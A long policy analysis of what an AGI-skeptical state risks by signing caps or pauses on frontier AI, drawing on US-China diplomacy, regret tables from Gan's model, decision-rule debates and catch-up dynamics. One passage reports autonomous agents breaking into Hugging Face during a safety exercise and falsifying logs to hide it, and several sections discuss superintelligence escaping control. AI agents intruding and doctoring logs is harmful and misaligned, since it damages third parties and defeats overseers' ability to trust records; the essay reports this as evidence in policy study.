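# What a state that doubts AGI risks by accepting limits on frontier AI

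## Which states doubt AGI, and what would a limit on frontier AI ask of them?

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that matches or exceeds people at most cognitive tasks. Definitions vary slightly. *Superpowers and AGI* (2026), a report from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, sets a somewhat lower bar of human-level performance on "a wide variety of tasks". Superintelligence usually means a later stage, at which AI far outperforms the best people at nearly everything. Frontier AI is the most capable AI at a given time. At present that means general-purpose models, which a small number of companies train on very large numbers of specialised chips.

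President Trump dislikes the term "artificial intelligence" and calls the whole technology "super intelligence", or SI, and US government texts now use his term. A White House document about "SI" is therefore about AI in general, and its use of the term is not evidence that the White House expects superintelligence in the strict sense.

A frontier limit is an agreed cap or pause on developing the most capable AI systems. Here, the skeptic is a state that signs one while doubting that AGI is near or important, and the believer is its rival, which expects AGI to matter greatly. The skeptic gives up little if it is right. If it is wrong, AGI may prove decisive, giving its holder an advantage over rivals large enough to settle major conflicts of interest, and the skeptic will have given up some of its own chance at that advantage. How much it could lose depends a good deal on which limit it signed.

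### What the limits would forbid

The easiest limit to write down is a cap on training compute, the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. Ten thousand AI chips, each performing 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second, complete about 3.5 × 10^25 operations in a hundred days. A cap of 10^25 would force the developer to stop that run after 29 days. Regulators already use such figures for less restrictive purposes. The European Union's AI Act presumes that a model trained on more than 10^25 operations poses "systemic risk" and places extra duties on its developer, whereas a cap would prohibit training beyond the threshold. A fixed cap becomes less restrictive as training methods improve. If the compute needed for a given ability halves every year, then after three years developers could train models within the cap that would have needed eight times the cap at the start. The parties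 must therefore either keep lowering the cap or accept slow growth in capability.

A full pause stops all new frontier training, for a fixed term or until the parties agree that some condition holds. Deciding what counts as new is difficult, because developers keep improving a finished model for months by training it further on particular tasks. A pause that didn't cover this further training would let a good deal of progress continue.

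A capability threshold prohibits systems that can do certain things, such as run AI research without human help or break into well-defended networks. This targets what people fear most directly. But someone has to test for these abilities, and a developer may learn that a system has crossed the threshold only after training it. CNAS acknowledges that AGI's emergence may be neither discrete nor observable. If so, a threshold set at AGI itself would be very hard to apply.

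A limit could also ban some kinds of research, such as work on more efficient training methods or on systems that automate AI research. Such a ban is hard to check because the work can need few people and few chips. An agreement can also combine different kinds of limits, as the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) does in a draft international agreement that includes both a compute cap and research restrictions.

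None of these limits need restrict the use of existing models, which is the main reason a limit can seem to ask little of a state. A government that mainly wants AI in its factories, hospitals and ministries would lose almost nothing under a cap set above the models it already runs. It would lose more under a low cap. A research ban would do a different kind of harm, because it would erode the expertise the state would need if it ever changed its mind about AGI. The claim that a skeptical state gives up little by accepting limits is therefore fair for some limits and doubtful for others.

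### Why a state that doubts AGI might sign

A state that doubts AGI judges what it would give up under a limit by its own estimate of how likely AGI is. If it expects its frontier program to yield only slightly better software, it would see itself as giving up little, however much a state that expects AGI values the same program. This difference makes a bargain possible, because the state that expects AGI should be willing to offer far more for the skeptic's restraint than the skeptic thinks that restraint is worth.

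The United States and China already have a forum where they could negotiate such a deal. China's commerce ministry said in September that the two countries had held their first AI dialogue within their regular economic and trade consultations, according to *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026) in Global Times, a Chinese state media outlet. The same negotiators are working on tariff cuts covering some $30 billion of imports on each side. Access to American chips is also in dispute. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the H200, Nvidia's second-tier AI chip, remains the most advanced that China can buy under licence, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), which carries a Reuters report. A believer could offer tariff cuts or chips, though chips would be an odd thing to offer because they add to the skeptic's own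 ability to build frontier systems. Neither government has publicly offered a deal of this kind.

A state that thinks talk of machines surpassing people is overblown may still have reasons to accept a limit on frontier AI. It may fear hacking by AI agents or accidents in military systems.

Doubt about AGI can also be a reason not to sign, which arguments for signing tend to leave out. If AGI is distant, a limit that guards against it sacrifices little but also prevents little. A government that sees no danger may regard any restriction as a pure loss of growth and prestige. A skeptical state is therefore a natural signatory only if the limit's burden is small or someone else bears it.

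### How real is the doubt?

China is the state most often described as doubting AGI. On a common reading, Beijing wants to spread useful AI through the economy and leaves the pursuit of AGI to American companies. The main evidence cited is the "AI+" plan that China's State Council issued in August 2025, which sets out how AI should be used in science, industry, consumption and public administration, with milestones for 2027, 2030 and 2035.

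Jamestown Foundation's *AGI Has Quietly Become Central to Beijing's AI Strategy* uses many of the same documents to dispute this reading. It argues that the Communist Party treats frontier breakthroughs and wide deployment as two halves of one strategy, so evidence of deployment doesn't show that the Party is indifferent to AGI. Its history starts with the national AI plan of 2017, which listed general AI models and strong generalisation among its research aims. At a 2018 session, Xi Jinping urged scientists to explore uncharted areas of AI, and in 2020 the Beijing Institute for General Artificial Intelligence opened with municipal and ministry backing. In 2023 Beijing's city government called for exploring "new paths toward AGI". In April 2025 Shanghai listed subfields of an AGI program, and Xi told the Politburo to seize the lead in AI.

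This evidence refutes the claim that nobody in the Chinese state cares about AGI, but it is weaker proof that AGI is central. The Jamestown Foundation concedes that Xi's 2018 speech did not use the term, and its reading of the AI+ plan depends on treating agents and foundation models as "AGI-adjacent". The Chinese phrase for AGI can also mean general-purpose AI, which is much less ambitious, and two of the provincial examples are competitions for applications. The most direct statement in the piece, that AGI is a certainty and superintelligence the ultimate goal, comes from the chief executive of Alibaba, who has an interest in appealing to investors.

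An August 2026 CNAS report takes a position between the two. It uses four ways of interpreting developments in China to judge whether and how far the country is pursuing AGI, and concludes that none is sufficient alone and that a "messy and still-developing mix" of all four is the best description. AGI is becoming a higher priority for Beijing, but it does not orient China's AI community as it does Silicon Valley's, and it may never do so. This seems the most defensible of the three views, partly because it allows for disagreement within a very large state. It also means that the skeptic in any negotiation may be the faction in power at the time rather than the state as a whole.

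Some American officials have also doubted that AGI is near. In August 2025 David Sacks, then the White House's adviser on AI and cryptocurrency, wrote on X that predictions of a rapid take-off to AGI had proved wrong, because the leading models were clustering together instead of one pulling ahead. Sriram Krishnan, a White House policy adviser on AI, dismissed the idea of imminent AGI as a harmful distraction. President Trump now talks very differently. On 20 November 2026 he told reporters, "Whoever wins SI wins," according to Global Times' *Trump speaks highly of China visit, signaling continued positive momentum in ties* (2026), which cites CBS News. Given what he means by SI, the remark is about the importance of AI and leaves open whether AGI is close. Still, the administration's attitude changed within fifteen months, and a treaty would have to outlast several such changes.

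### What Washington and Beijing have agreed

As of December 2026 the two governments have a dialogue and a plan for an incident channel. They have announced no cap, pause or other limit on development.

The talks go back to Trump's visit to Beijing in May, where the two presidents agreed that their governments should hold a dialogue on AI, as a foreign ministry spokesperson confirmed in Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026). The written commitments date from Xi's visit to Washington in September. ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both governments' texts, which nearly match, though the American text uses "SI" throughout where the Chinese text uses "AI", and one sets the next exchange "by" November and the other "in" November. Both passages establish a dialogue to "exchange views on risks and benefits" and a "bilateral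 communication channel" for incidents, but neither restricts what anyone may build.

Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, noted that it was unclear which incidents would qualify for the channel or what each side would tell the other. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, told VOA, the US-funded broadcaster, that both countries would first need domestic rules requiring their big AI companies to report serious incidents, and then a shared threshold for notifying each other. A limit on frontier AI would need far more than this, since each side would have to learn about training runs that the other had strong reasons to hide.

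In November the two sides made statements about AI but agreed little in writing. Sputnik's *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026), a Russian state media report, says that on the 10th Bessent told the National Committee on US-China Relations he expected the dialogue to cover methods for testing advanced models before release. The presidents met in Shenzhen on the 19th. BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) reports that Trump told NBC afterwards that they favoured "at least minimum guardrails" and had not gone into what "minimum" meant. Xi called for coordination against AI's safety risks and for keeping AI under human control, according to Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026), which took its account from Xinhua.

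Bessent then announced that the two men had also agreed to keep humans involved in military decisions that use AI. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* notes that no written statement from the talks contains this agreement. TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* adds that neither government has explained how anyone would monitor it. Even if both sides honour it fully, the agreement limits only how they use AI in war, not how they develop it.

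Both sides had confirmed the next formal round of the dialogue for 27 November, according to *中美人工智慧對話 登場*, a report on 聯合新聞網, the website of Taiwan's United Daily News. Neither government seems to have published an account of it since, so it is uncertain whether the round took place. Trump and Xi are due to meet again in mid-December, at the G20 summit in Miami.

There is little sign that a limit is coming. At the Shenzhen summit, Trump said his government opposed "anything to control or stifle SI" and would not allow it, according to Korea JoongAng Daily's *Trump hails ‘super intelligence’ while calls for caution at APEC summit*. VOA reported that Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official now at the Council on Foreign Relations, thought September's modest results might already be close to the most the relationship could bear. Some American politicians want much more, but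 they do not set policy. Representative Yassamin Ansari, a Democrat, called in November for an urgent pause on advanced AI and a ban on superintelligence.

### The gap, and whether the doubt can last

McGuire also described the United States as ahead in AI and China as close enough to believe that it can catch up. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the field, estimated in January 2026 that the best Chinese models had trailed the best American ones by about seven months on average since 2023. That figure is an average and nearly a year old, so it gives only a rough idea of the lag today. The gap looks larger in chips. Bessent said in November that China was "probably many years behind" in building its own, though he was defending export controls at the time and had reason to stress the gap. The Commerce Department had tightened those controls days earlier, restricting the use of advanced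 chips that Chinese entities rent in data centres abroad. If China is the skeptic, then, it would be signing while behind the United States, and the same text would affect the two countries quite differently.

A state can doubt that AGI is near or doubt that it would be decisive. The first doubt has become harder to defend over the past year. In July, during what was meant to be a safety exercise, nearly 700 autonomous agents built with OpenAI models broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models, and tried to hide their activity by falsifying logs. Skill at hacking is far from skill at most cognitive tasks, and a government may still think that much progress remains to be made. But it can no longer treat AI that pursues long, coordinated and unsupervised work as speculation, and confidence that AGI is decades away would be hard to justify. The second doubt is easier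 to defend. CNAS argues that a state with AGI would still have to turn it into wealth and power, on tasks where it was worth the cost, and that this could sometimes fail. Hacking incidents and test scores are very weak evidence about whether it would. A skeptical state that accepts limits today is therefore relying mostly on the second doubt, whether or not it realises this, and evidence may settle that doubt only after AGI has arrived.

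## How large is the regret if the doubt proves wrong?

In decision theory, regret is the difference between what a choice yielded and what the best available choice would have yielded, given how things turned out. If a state that doubts AGI signs a limit and AGI then proves decisive, signing might yield 3, for example, when refusing would have yielded 5. The regret of signing is then 2. Regret can be large even when the decision was sensible.

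A state can't know its regret in advance, but it can list the ways events might go and work out the regret of each option in each case. If w(a, s) is the value of option a in circumstances s, the regret of a in s is the highest w(b, s) among all available options b, minus w(a, s). In 1951 the statistician Leonard Savage proposed a rule called minimax regret, under which a decision-maker finds the largest regret each option could bring and picks the option whose largest regret is smallest.

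The main alternatives to minimax regret are expected value and maximin. Under expected value, the state weights each outcome by its probability and picks the option with the highest average. Under maximin, it ignores probabilities and picks the option whose worst outcome is least bad. Under minimax regret, it also ignores probabilities, but it compares each outcome with the best one it could have had in the same circumstances. A disaster that would have happened under every option therefore adds no regret.

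Economists have not settled which decision rule is right. Dominitz and Manski (2025), in *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence*, find near-consensus only on discarding any option when another is never worse and sometimes better. They argue that there are reasonable ways to choose among the remaining options, but no best one. They are skeptics of a kind themselves, since they see no sign that today's dominant AI methods will outperform people at drawing conclusions from incomplete data, and they treat this as a warning about pursuing superintelligence.

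### Putting numbers on the choice

To calculate regret, a state needs some model of what it stands to gain and lose. Gan (2026), in *Agreements Have a Clock*, offers a compact one for two countries that are deciding whether to pause frontier AI. Each country places a value Y on surviving, apart from any strategic advantage, and an extra value Z on strategic control. If both countries pause or both race, a country gets a share χ of that control. Developing frontier AI costs c and pausing costs d. A catastrophe destroys both Y and Z, and its probability is p0 if neither country advances, p1 if one does and p2 if both do. Three payoffs matter to a state that is thinking of signing:

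- Both sides keep the agreement: (1 − p0)(Y + χZ) − d
- Both sides race: (1 − p2)(Y + χZ) − c
- The rival cheats and the state doesn't respond in time: (1 − p1)Y − d

The sums below keep several values from Gan's example: Y = 1, equal shares of control, a development cost of 0.8 and a pausing cost of 0.2. Gan sets Z at 4 and says that no evidence guides his choice of Y or Z. To represent a skeptic's uncertainty, the sums replace that 4 with a value for each of three possible worlds. In the first, AGI is marginal, control adds only 0.5, and there is no risk of catastrophe. In the second, AGI is decisive and dangerous. Control is worth 20, and the risk matches Gan's example, at 10% if both pause, 20% if one advances and 40% if both race. In the third, AGI is decisive and safe, with control worth 20 and no risk. The results apply Gan's formulas to illustrative values and are not his findings.

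In the dangerous world, for instance, a race yields 0.6 × 11 − 0.8 = 5.8, and an agreement that both sides keep yields 0.9 × 11 − 0.2 = 9.7.

| World | The rival | Payoff of signing | Payoff of refusing | Regret of signing | Regret of refusing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AGI marginal | complies | 1.05 | 0.45 | 0 | 0.60 |
| AGI marginal | cheats | 0.80 | 0.45 | 0 | 0.35 |
| Decisive and dangerous | complies | 9.7 | 5.8 | 0 | 3.9 |
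| Decisive and dangerous | cheats | 0.6 | 5.8 | 5.2 | 0 |
| Decisive and safe | complies | 10.8 | 10.2 | 0 | 0.6 |
| Decisive and safe | cheats | 0.8 | 10.2 | 9.4 | 0 |

If the skeptic refuses to sign, both sides race, because the believer is then free of limits too. A state that alone pushed ahead in the dangerous world would get 16.0, which is 6.3 more than even a kept agreement would give it. But the skeptic could not have gained that unopposed lead by refusing, so counting the 6.3 as a loss from signing would inflate the regret.

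"Cheats" means that the rival secretly advances and the skeptic doesn't respond in time. If the skeptic finds out early enough and restarts its program, it receives the race payoff in Gan's model and is little worse off for having signed, apart from the inspections.

### The loss comes from a rival that cheats

The skeptic never regrets an agreement that both sides keep, even if AGI turns out to be decisive. It gives up a great prize, but so does its rival, and in this model its share of control is the same as it would have been in a race. It also saves 0.6 in costs and, in the dangerous world, avoids much of the risk.

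If the rival cheats, the skeptic loses 5.2 by signing in the dangerous world and 9.4 in the safe one. The loss is larger in the safe world because the race the skeptic gave up would have been worth more.

These results depend on some strong simplifications, most importantly that racing would not have changed the skeptic's share of control. In the safe world, the skeptic would regret even a kept agreement if racing would have raised that share by more than three percentage points. In the dangerous world, a state with half of control would regret it only if it expected racing to bring its share above 82%. The table therefore leaves out the regret from a limit that freezes a state in a position it would otherwise have improved.

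The sums also leave out commercial gains. Without those gains, a frontier program in the marginal world is mostly waste, since the state spends 0.8 to win control worth 0.25. But frontier models do earn money, and if racing brought in more than 0.6 in profits that a pause would forgo, the skeptic would regret signing in the marginal world even if its rival complied.

The regret also depends on what the skeptic would have done had it refused. A government that thinks AGI unimportant may not race. If it refuses the limit and stays idle while the believer advances, it gets the same payoff as a state that signs and whose rival cheats, which is 0.6 in the dangerous world and 0.8 in the other two. In these calculations, signing therefore can't leave it worse off, and leaves it better off if the rival complies. The large regrets apply to a state that would have raced. Refusing does let an idle state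 start a program later without breaking a promise, but the model assigns no value to that freedom.

### What each rule recommends

If AGI is marginal, signing is better than refusing whether the rival complies or cheats. A state certain that AGI is marginal could therefore dismiss refusal without choosing a decision rule. No government should be that certain, so the choice of rule matters.

Under minimax regret, a skeptic that considers the marginal and dangerous worlds possible should refuse to sign, because its worst regret is 5.2 from signing and 3.9 from refusing. Adding the safe world strengthens the case for refusal, since it raises the worst regret from signing to 9.4 and leaves the worst regret from refusing unchanged.

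Maximin leads the skeptic to the opposite choice, signing, because the worst outcome of signing is 0.6, when the rival cheats in the dangerous world, while the worst outcome of refusing is 0.45, when both sides waste money on a race for something marginal. Yet in the case where signing gives 0.6, refusing would have given 5.8. The result also depends on Gan's assumption that a country left without control keeps everything else it values. If domination by the rival destroyed about a fifth of that, maximin would also favour refusal.

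Calculating expected value requires a probability that the rival cheats, assumed here to be 30%. Signing then averages 0.98 in the marginal world, against 0.45 for refusing, and 6.97 in the dangerous world, against 5.8. Signing is better in both, so the chance of the dangerous world is no reason to refuse. In the safe world, signing averages 7.8 and refusing yields 10.2. For a skeptic who otherwise expects AGI to be marginal, signing is therefore better only if the probability of the safe world is below about 18%. A state that gives decisive AGI a 5% chance is well under that threshold, but its 5% estimate is the judgement that may be wrong.

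A skeptic convinced that AGI would be decisive could still sign if it trusted its rival enough. Signing does better on average until the chance of cheating reaches 43% in the dangerous world, or 6% in the safe world.

Assuming a single rate of cheating probably makes the agreement look better than it is. In the dangerous world, a successful cheat gets 16.0 instead of the 9.7 from complying, and in the safe world 20.2 instead of 10.8. In the marginal world, cheating would lower its payoff from 1.05 to 0.70, contrary to Gan's assumption that unanswered cheating always has the highest payoff. This should not reassure the skeptic much, because the believer acts on what it expects AGI to be worth. If AGI is decisive, the believer may also see the signs first and cheat more readily. If it cheats 10% of the time when AGI is marginal and 50% of the time when AGI is decisive, the skeptic should sign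 only if it puts the probability of the dangerous world below about 47%, or that of the safe world below about 12%.

The result also depends on Z, the value of control relative to survival without it, particularly under minimax regret. With Gan's value of 4, the worst regret is 0.4 from signing and 1.5 from refusing, so minimax regret favours signing. It favours refusing once Z exceeds about 11. Expected value is less sensitive to Z, and at a 30% chance of cheating it favours signing in the dangerous world whatever the value of Z.

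### How far to trust minimax regret

Minimax regret ignores probabilities, which is its obvious weakness. A state that follows it would refuse limits whether it put the chance of decisive AGI at 1% or 90%, so a skeptic's doubt would not affect its decision.

The rule's answer can also change when the state considers an option that it then rejects. In the earlier example with the marginal and dangerous worlds, the skeptic refuses. Suppose it could also sign and run a risky secret program. In the dangerous world, this program would yield 11.5 if the rival complied and nothing if the rival cheated too. In the marginal world, it would yield the same as a race. The maximum regret from refusing is now 5.7, because the secret program would have done better against a compliant rival. The maximum is still 5.2 for honest signing, and it is 5.8 for the secret program, so the skeptic should now sign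 honestly instead of refusing.

The statistician Herman Chernoff raised this objection in 1954, and theorists now describe it as a violation of the independence of irrelevant alternatives. *Choice Structures in Games* (2023) gives a small example in which a player who minimises regret is indifferent among three actions, but strictly prefers one of the remaining two when the third is removed. Maximin does not have this fault. *Minimax decision rules for planning under uncertainty* (2022) says such failures are very widespread when decision-makers use regret, and that pairwise comparisons can form a cycle. A government that compared treaty drafts two at a time might then find that each draft lost to another, and the order of the comparisons could determine which draft it chose.

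*Maximin Safety* (2015) explains, however, that adding an option plainly inferior to an existing one can't change a choice under minimax regret, so an official could not manipulate the decision by adding bad options. To change the choice, an added option has to be the best one in at least some circumstances, as the secret program was.

Defenders of the rule reply that the alternative is worse, because nobody has trustworthy probabilities for questions like this. In *Coping with Inductive Risk When Theories are Underdetermined*, Manski (2026) criticises policy analysts for "incredible certitude", meaning exact predictions that rest on assumptions nobody can support. A claim that AGI has a 7% chance of being decisive would be an example. In *Econometrics For Decision Making* (2019), he argues that maximum regret measures how much ignorance can damage a decision, and concludes that Chernoff's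 objection is not a sound reason to dismiss the rule. *Dynamically Consistent Statistical Decisions* (2026) also accepts the violation as well known. Its theory starts from what a person would choose from each list of options and does not use a single ranking that holds for every list.

Researchers still use the rule for policy when they can't agree on probabilities. In *Robustness to Model Uncertainties Drives More Rapid CO2 Emissions Reductions* (2026), climate economists built 100 model structures from the published literature. They had no strong consensus on how likely each was to be right, so they looked for the policy with the smallest maximum regret across all 100.

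Minimax regret doesn't require a state to estimate probabilities, but it does require payoffs, and nobody knows what decisive AGI would be worth to a government. The climate researchers had published models of the damage, while a skeptic of AGI has only a made-up Z, so the difference between 5.2 and 3.9 is too fragile a basis for refusing a treaty. The regret table also shows that nearly all the danger in signing comes from a rival that cheats undetected, and this result is more robust because it holds across a wide range of values for Z.

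### A trailing state has less to lose

Assuming equal shares of control is generous to a state that is behind. A share can represent a literal division of control between two countries. It can also represent a chance of winning all of it, if the government values a 40% chance of full control as much as a certain 40% share.

A weak contender loses less when its rival cheats, because it would probably have lost the race anyway. With a share of 40%, the skeptic's regret when the rival cheats falls from 5.2 to 4.0 in the dangerous world and from 9.4 to 7.4 in the safe one. If the chance of cheating is 30%, signing remains the better bet until the skeptic puts the probability of the safe world above 23%, instead of 18%. Minimax regret switches from refusing to signing when the share falls to about 28%. With a share of 25%, regret in the dangerous world is 2.2 for signing and 2.4 for refusing.

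A state can have low regret without doing well. In the dangerous world, a state with a 25% share gets only 5.2 from a kept agreement, while an equal gets 9.7. Regret includes only the loss from signing, so it leaves out the loss from already being behind.

Signing the same limit is riskier for a skeptic that leads than for one that trails, at least if racing would not have helped the trailing state catch up. A skeptical United States that could expect 60% of control from a race would lose 6.4 in the dangerous world and 11.4 in the safe one if its rival cheated. The rival would also be more tempted to cheat. A believer that expects only 40% of control from a kept agreement gains 8.1 by cheating successfully in the dangerous world, compared with 6.3 for a believer on equal footing.

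### Would decisive AI also endanger its builder?

The size of the regret depends largely on whether a decisive AGI would be safe or dangerous. The usual argument for racing is that the first state to build superintelligence would gain a decisive military advantage, so no great power can let a rival build it first. People who make this argument tend to treat loss of control as a problem the winner will manage.

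In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman (2024) accept for the sake of argument that AGI would give a state a decisive military advantage, but argue that this is a reason not to race for it. A system that could overwhelm a great power's armed forces could also overwhelm the state that built it, if that state lost control of it. They argue that the premise also makes loss of control more likely. For the advantage to be decisive, the system must improve too quickly for rivals to catch up or intervene, which would leave its developers very little time to work out how to control it. A race makes this worse by drawing money and staff away from research on control. They add that a state that expects to lose its nuclear deterrent might attack the leader's data centres before the system is finished, and that even a controlled system could give a small group unprecedented power at home.

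The point about severity is hard to dispute once the premise is granted, but it doesn't show that loss of control is likely. Katzke and Futerman take no position on that, and report that experts disagree about how hard a superintelligence would be to control. Their argument from speed is weaker. They concede that a leader might pull away gradually, though they think rivals would notice and respond. They also chose superintelligence because it is the clearest case of decisive advantage, and accept that a state might benefit from AGI by spreading it through the economy, which would be slower and allow more time for both safety work and foreign competition. So AGI could still prove both decisive and fairly safe for its builder, and a cheated signatory would regret accepting limits most in that case.

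A state may accept the danger and build anyway. Katzke and Futerman imagine that the United States sees a 10% chance of losing control of a superintelligence it builds, and a 20% chance that China will build one if the United States holds back. It expects a Chinese superintelligence to lead to either loss of control or Chinese dominance. If it regards those outcomes as equally bad, it builds. An agreement that cut the 20% to below 10% would reverse the decision, so even in this example China's compliance matters more than the absolute danger.

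The size of the risk still changes what a skeptic should do. With Z at 20 and the other risks unchanged, minimax regret favours refusing if the risk from a race is 40%, but signing if it is above about 46%, because the state would then badly regret a race. Gan's own scenario is grimmer than his example. In it, a full race ends in catastrophe 80% of the time, and a three-year pause, if kept, reduces this to 2.3%. With those figures, the regret of refusing is about 9.1 and the regret of signing is at most 1.4. In his milder case, where a race carries a 28% risk, the regret of signing is at least 6.3 and that of refusing is at most 3.7. The 80% figure is based on a judgement by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, not on measurement. People who disagree about the danger will therefore disagree about whether to sign, even if they share every other assumption.

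The level of danger also affects whether the rival complies. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) model two firms that choose how fast to develop a technology while safety work advances at a fixed pace. If the technology gets ahead of safety, both firms face a shared risk of disaster. When that risk is low, racing is the only stable outcome. When it is moderate, racing and restraint are both stable, and when it is high, only restraint is. Fudenberg and Koh think the results might also apply to the United States and China. If they do, a rival is most likely to cheat when the risk of disaster is low, which is also when cheating harms the skeptic most.

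High risk may not be enough to make firms stop racing if they don't trust each other. In *Racing to Ruin*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) find that at high risk each firm wants to stop only if its rival stops too. They then assume each firm suspects that its rival is a fanatic who will never stop. If trust is low enough, every stable outcome is a race that ends in disaster.

Tan (2025), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, goes further and argues that even an enormous danger deters nobody once a race is under way. If the rival will deploy its system regardless, the catastrophe strikes both countries whether or not a state waits, so only the fear of coming second affects its decision. This assumes that a state's own restraint doesn't make the world safer. In Gan's example it does, since a second racer doubles the risk from 20% to 40%. Tan's reasoning applies best to the final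 stretch of a race and less well to a treaty signed beforehand, which could change what the rival does. It still gives a skeptic reason to doubt that fear alone will keep the believer to the agreed limits.

### When the fear of losing control makes a pause worthwhile

*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) examines how much a state must fear losing control before a moratorium on superintelligence serves its own interest. Each of two states either races or pauses. A safe win is worth 1, and a safe loss is worth 1 − W, where W is the winner's advantage and runs from 0 to 1. If a racing state wins, there is a 15% chance that its system escapes control, harming both sides by C. The 15% is based on surveys of AI researchers, and C is measured relative to the value of a safe win.

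The state's decision depends on what it believes the rival will do. For two equal states, with the winner taking everything and technological uncertainty at the paper's low setting, the formulas give two thresholds for C. A state prefers to pause if the rival pauses and C is above about 1.6, but if the rival races, it prefers to pause only if C is above about 8.9. Both states race if C is below the lower threshold, and between the two thresholds each will pause if it trusts the other to do so.

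In both the model and the regret table, a pause by both sides always beats a race between them. The two seem to conflict on trailing states. If the weaker state has a one-in-five chance of winning when both make the same choice, its threshold for joining a pausing rival rises to about 3.1, while the leader's falls almost to zero. The apparent conflict arises because Roussel and colleagues compare pausing with racing ahead of a rival that has stopped, which is a tempting chance for a trailing state, whereas the table compares signing with a race in which nobody stops. A trailing skeptic may therefore have good reason to sign and, if it ever changes its mind about AGI, a strong temptation to cheat.

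The paper has not been peer reviewed, and some of its steps are debatable. It says that doubt about whether superintelligence is possible makes pausing more attractive, but in its formulas the two states' chances of winning always add up to one, so one of them always builds superintelligence. Its evidence that governments increasingly fear losing control is largely open letters, opinion polls and summits from 2023 and 2024, and the claim fits poorly with President Trump's recent promise not to let anything "stifle" the technology. Two of the seven authors are affiliated with the Future of Life Institute, which has called for a prohibition on superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it would be safe.

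The model still helps explain how a skeptic could come to regret a pause. Roussel and colleagues give both states the same view of the stakes and leave differing beliefs about the danger to later work. But in their terms, a skeptic is a state that believes W is small. With the same settings, a state that puts W below about 0.39 will pause if its rival does, even if it assigns no extra penalty to losing control. Doubt about the prize leads a skeptic to pause, as fear leads a believer to. If AGI then proves decisive, the true W is close to 1, and a state that paused while its rival raced will regret it unless avoiding the danger was worth about nine safe wins.

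## Would a limit that both sides keep lock the skeptic into inferiority?

In the payoff table, if both sides fully comply with the agreement, each state holds the same share of control it would have won in a race. Whether that assumption is true depends on what the agreement keeps fixed.

Lock-in is a disadvantage that a state can no longer reverse without unacceptable sacrifice. A limit can freeze the capability gap, so that the trailing state's best models stay as far behind as they were on the day of signing. It can also freeze the state's capacity to close that gap, which consists of chips, electric power and skilled researchers. Finally, it can freeze the rules, so that a state that changes its mind about AGI needs its rival's consent to change the limit. A trailing state can probably tolerate a frozen gap for some years if its capacity keeps growing and it can lawfully withdraw. Losing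 capacity is worse, because the state would still be behind after the agreement ended.

### Equal ceilings, pauses and ratios

If a leader's largest training run used 10^26 operations and a follower's used 3 × 10^25, an equal ceiling at 10^26 would keep the leader from scaling up further but let the follower more than triple its scale. A mutual pause would hold both at their current scale, leaving the follower at 30% of the leader's. A fixed ratio, such as three units of compute for the follower to every five for the leader, would let both grow but make the follower's inferiority a term of the agreement.

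If the ceiling were 10^24 instead, both countries would already have passed it. The same limit would apply to both, but the leader would keep using its better models. So an equal ceiling helps a trailing state only if it is above what that state has already built.

An equal cap also lets the trailing state catch up only if that state has enough chips to reach it, and China's shortage of advanced chips could keep it below the cap. Because training methods keep improving, the country with the stronger researchers could pull further ahead while both obeyed the cap. Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, envisages raising the cap in gradual steps. Each step would favour whichever side had more idle chips at the time.

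### How long it takes to catch a leader that has halted

Gan models how a follower country closes a capability gap with the leader. The follower's own research adds a fixed amount of capability, a, each month. The follower also learns from the leader's work, and this diffusion closes a fixed fraction, δ, of the gap each month. With a gap of G, the follower gains a + δG per month, so it advances faster when the gap is wide because there is more to copy.

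If the leader halts when the gap is G0, the follower gains on it quickly at first and then more slowly, as there is less left to copy. Its own research has to carry it over the last stretch. The time it needs to draw level is

T* = ln(1 + u) / δ, where u = δG0 / a.

Here u is the ratio of copying to own research when the leader halts. With u at 3.9, copying supplies about 80% of the follower's progress at first. If δ is 13.2% a month, the time the follower takes to close the gap, T*, is ln(4.9) / 0.132, or 12 months. That is twice the six months it would have needed at its pre-halt pace, because copying fades.

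That formula holds the follower's research speed constant. In the full model, compute doubles every six months, which doubles research capacity every year. Gan sets the other values so that a follower six months behind still needs 12 months to catch up at the start of a pause. During the pause the gap stays the same, but chips keep accumulating, so the follower could close it faster. If the follower resumed work after one year and the leader stayed halted, catching up would take only 8.6 months, and after two years 5.7. If a treaty also stopped the growth of compute, Gan's equations give a catch-up time of about 15 months, however long the pause has lasted.

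A pause may help a trailing state less than this suggests, because the leader's compute grows too. In Gan's scenario, the most dangerous period of development runs from AI that automates machine-learning engineering to AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. Without a pause, the leader gets through this period in 18 months. After a three-year pause, it has eight times the research capacity and needs only 3.6 months. Even if a follower secretly kept advancing for all three years and overtook the halted leader, the leader would still finish first, in month 39.6. This is because a follower that has moved ahead has nobody left to copy, and its own research runs at about 13% of the leader's pace.

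An honest follower does even worse. In Gan's model, when the leader completes that period, the follower is only about 11% of the way through it if both sides keep a three-year pause, compared with about 36% if neither pauses. This comparison comes from solving Gan's equations and is not one he reports. It depends heavily on his assumption that copying closes a fixed share of the gap each calendar month, however fast the leader moves. If AI also speeds up copying, the follower would do better. The mechanism is still plausible: both sides store up compute during the pause, and after the restart the leader moves so fast that the follower has little time to learn from it. A trailing skeptic should therefore care at least as much about how a pause ends as about its terms while it lasts.

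A limit that slows the leader without stopping it, as a slowly rising ceiling might, has a better effect on the gap. If the leader advances at a steady pace v, the gap moves towards (v − a) / δ. In the constant-speed example, the leader moved 4.9 times as fast as the follower's own research, which kept the gap steady. If the limit cut that to twice the follower's speed and left the follower free to advance below the ceiling, the gap would shrink towards a quarter of its original size, with about 60% of it gone within a year. The follower would still be behind, but its disadvantage would be far smaller than under a pause.

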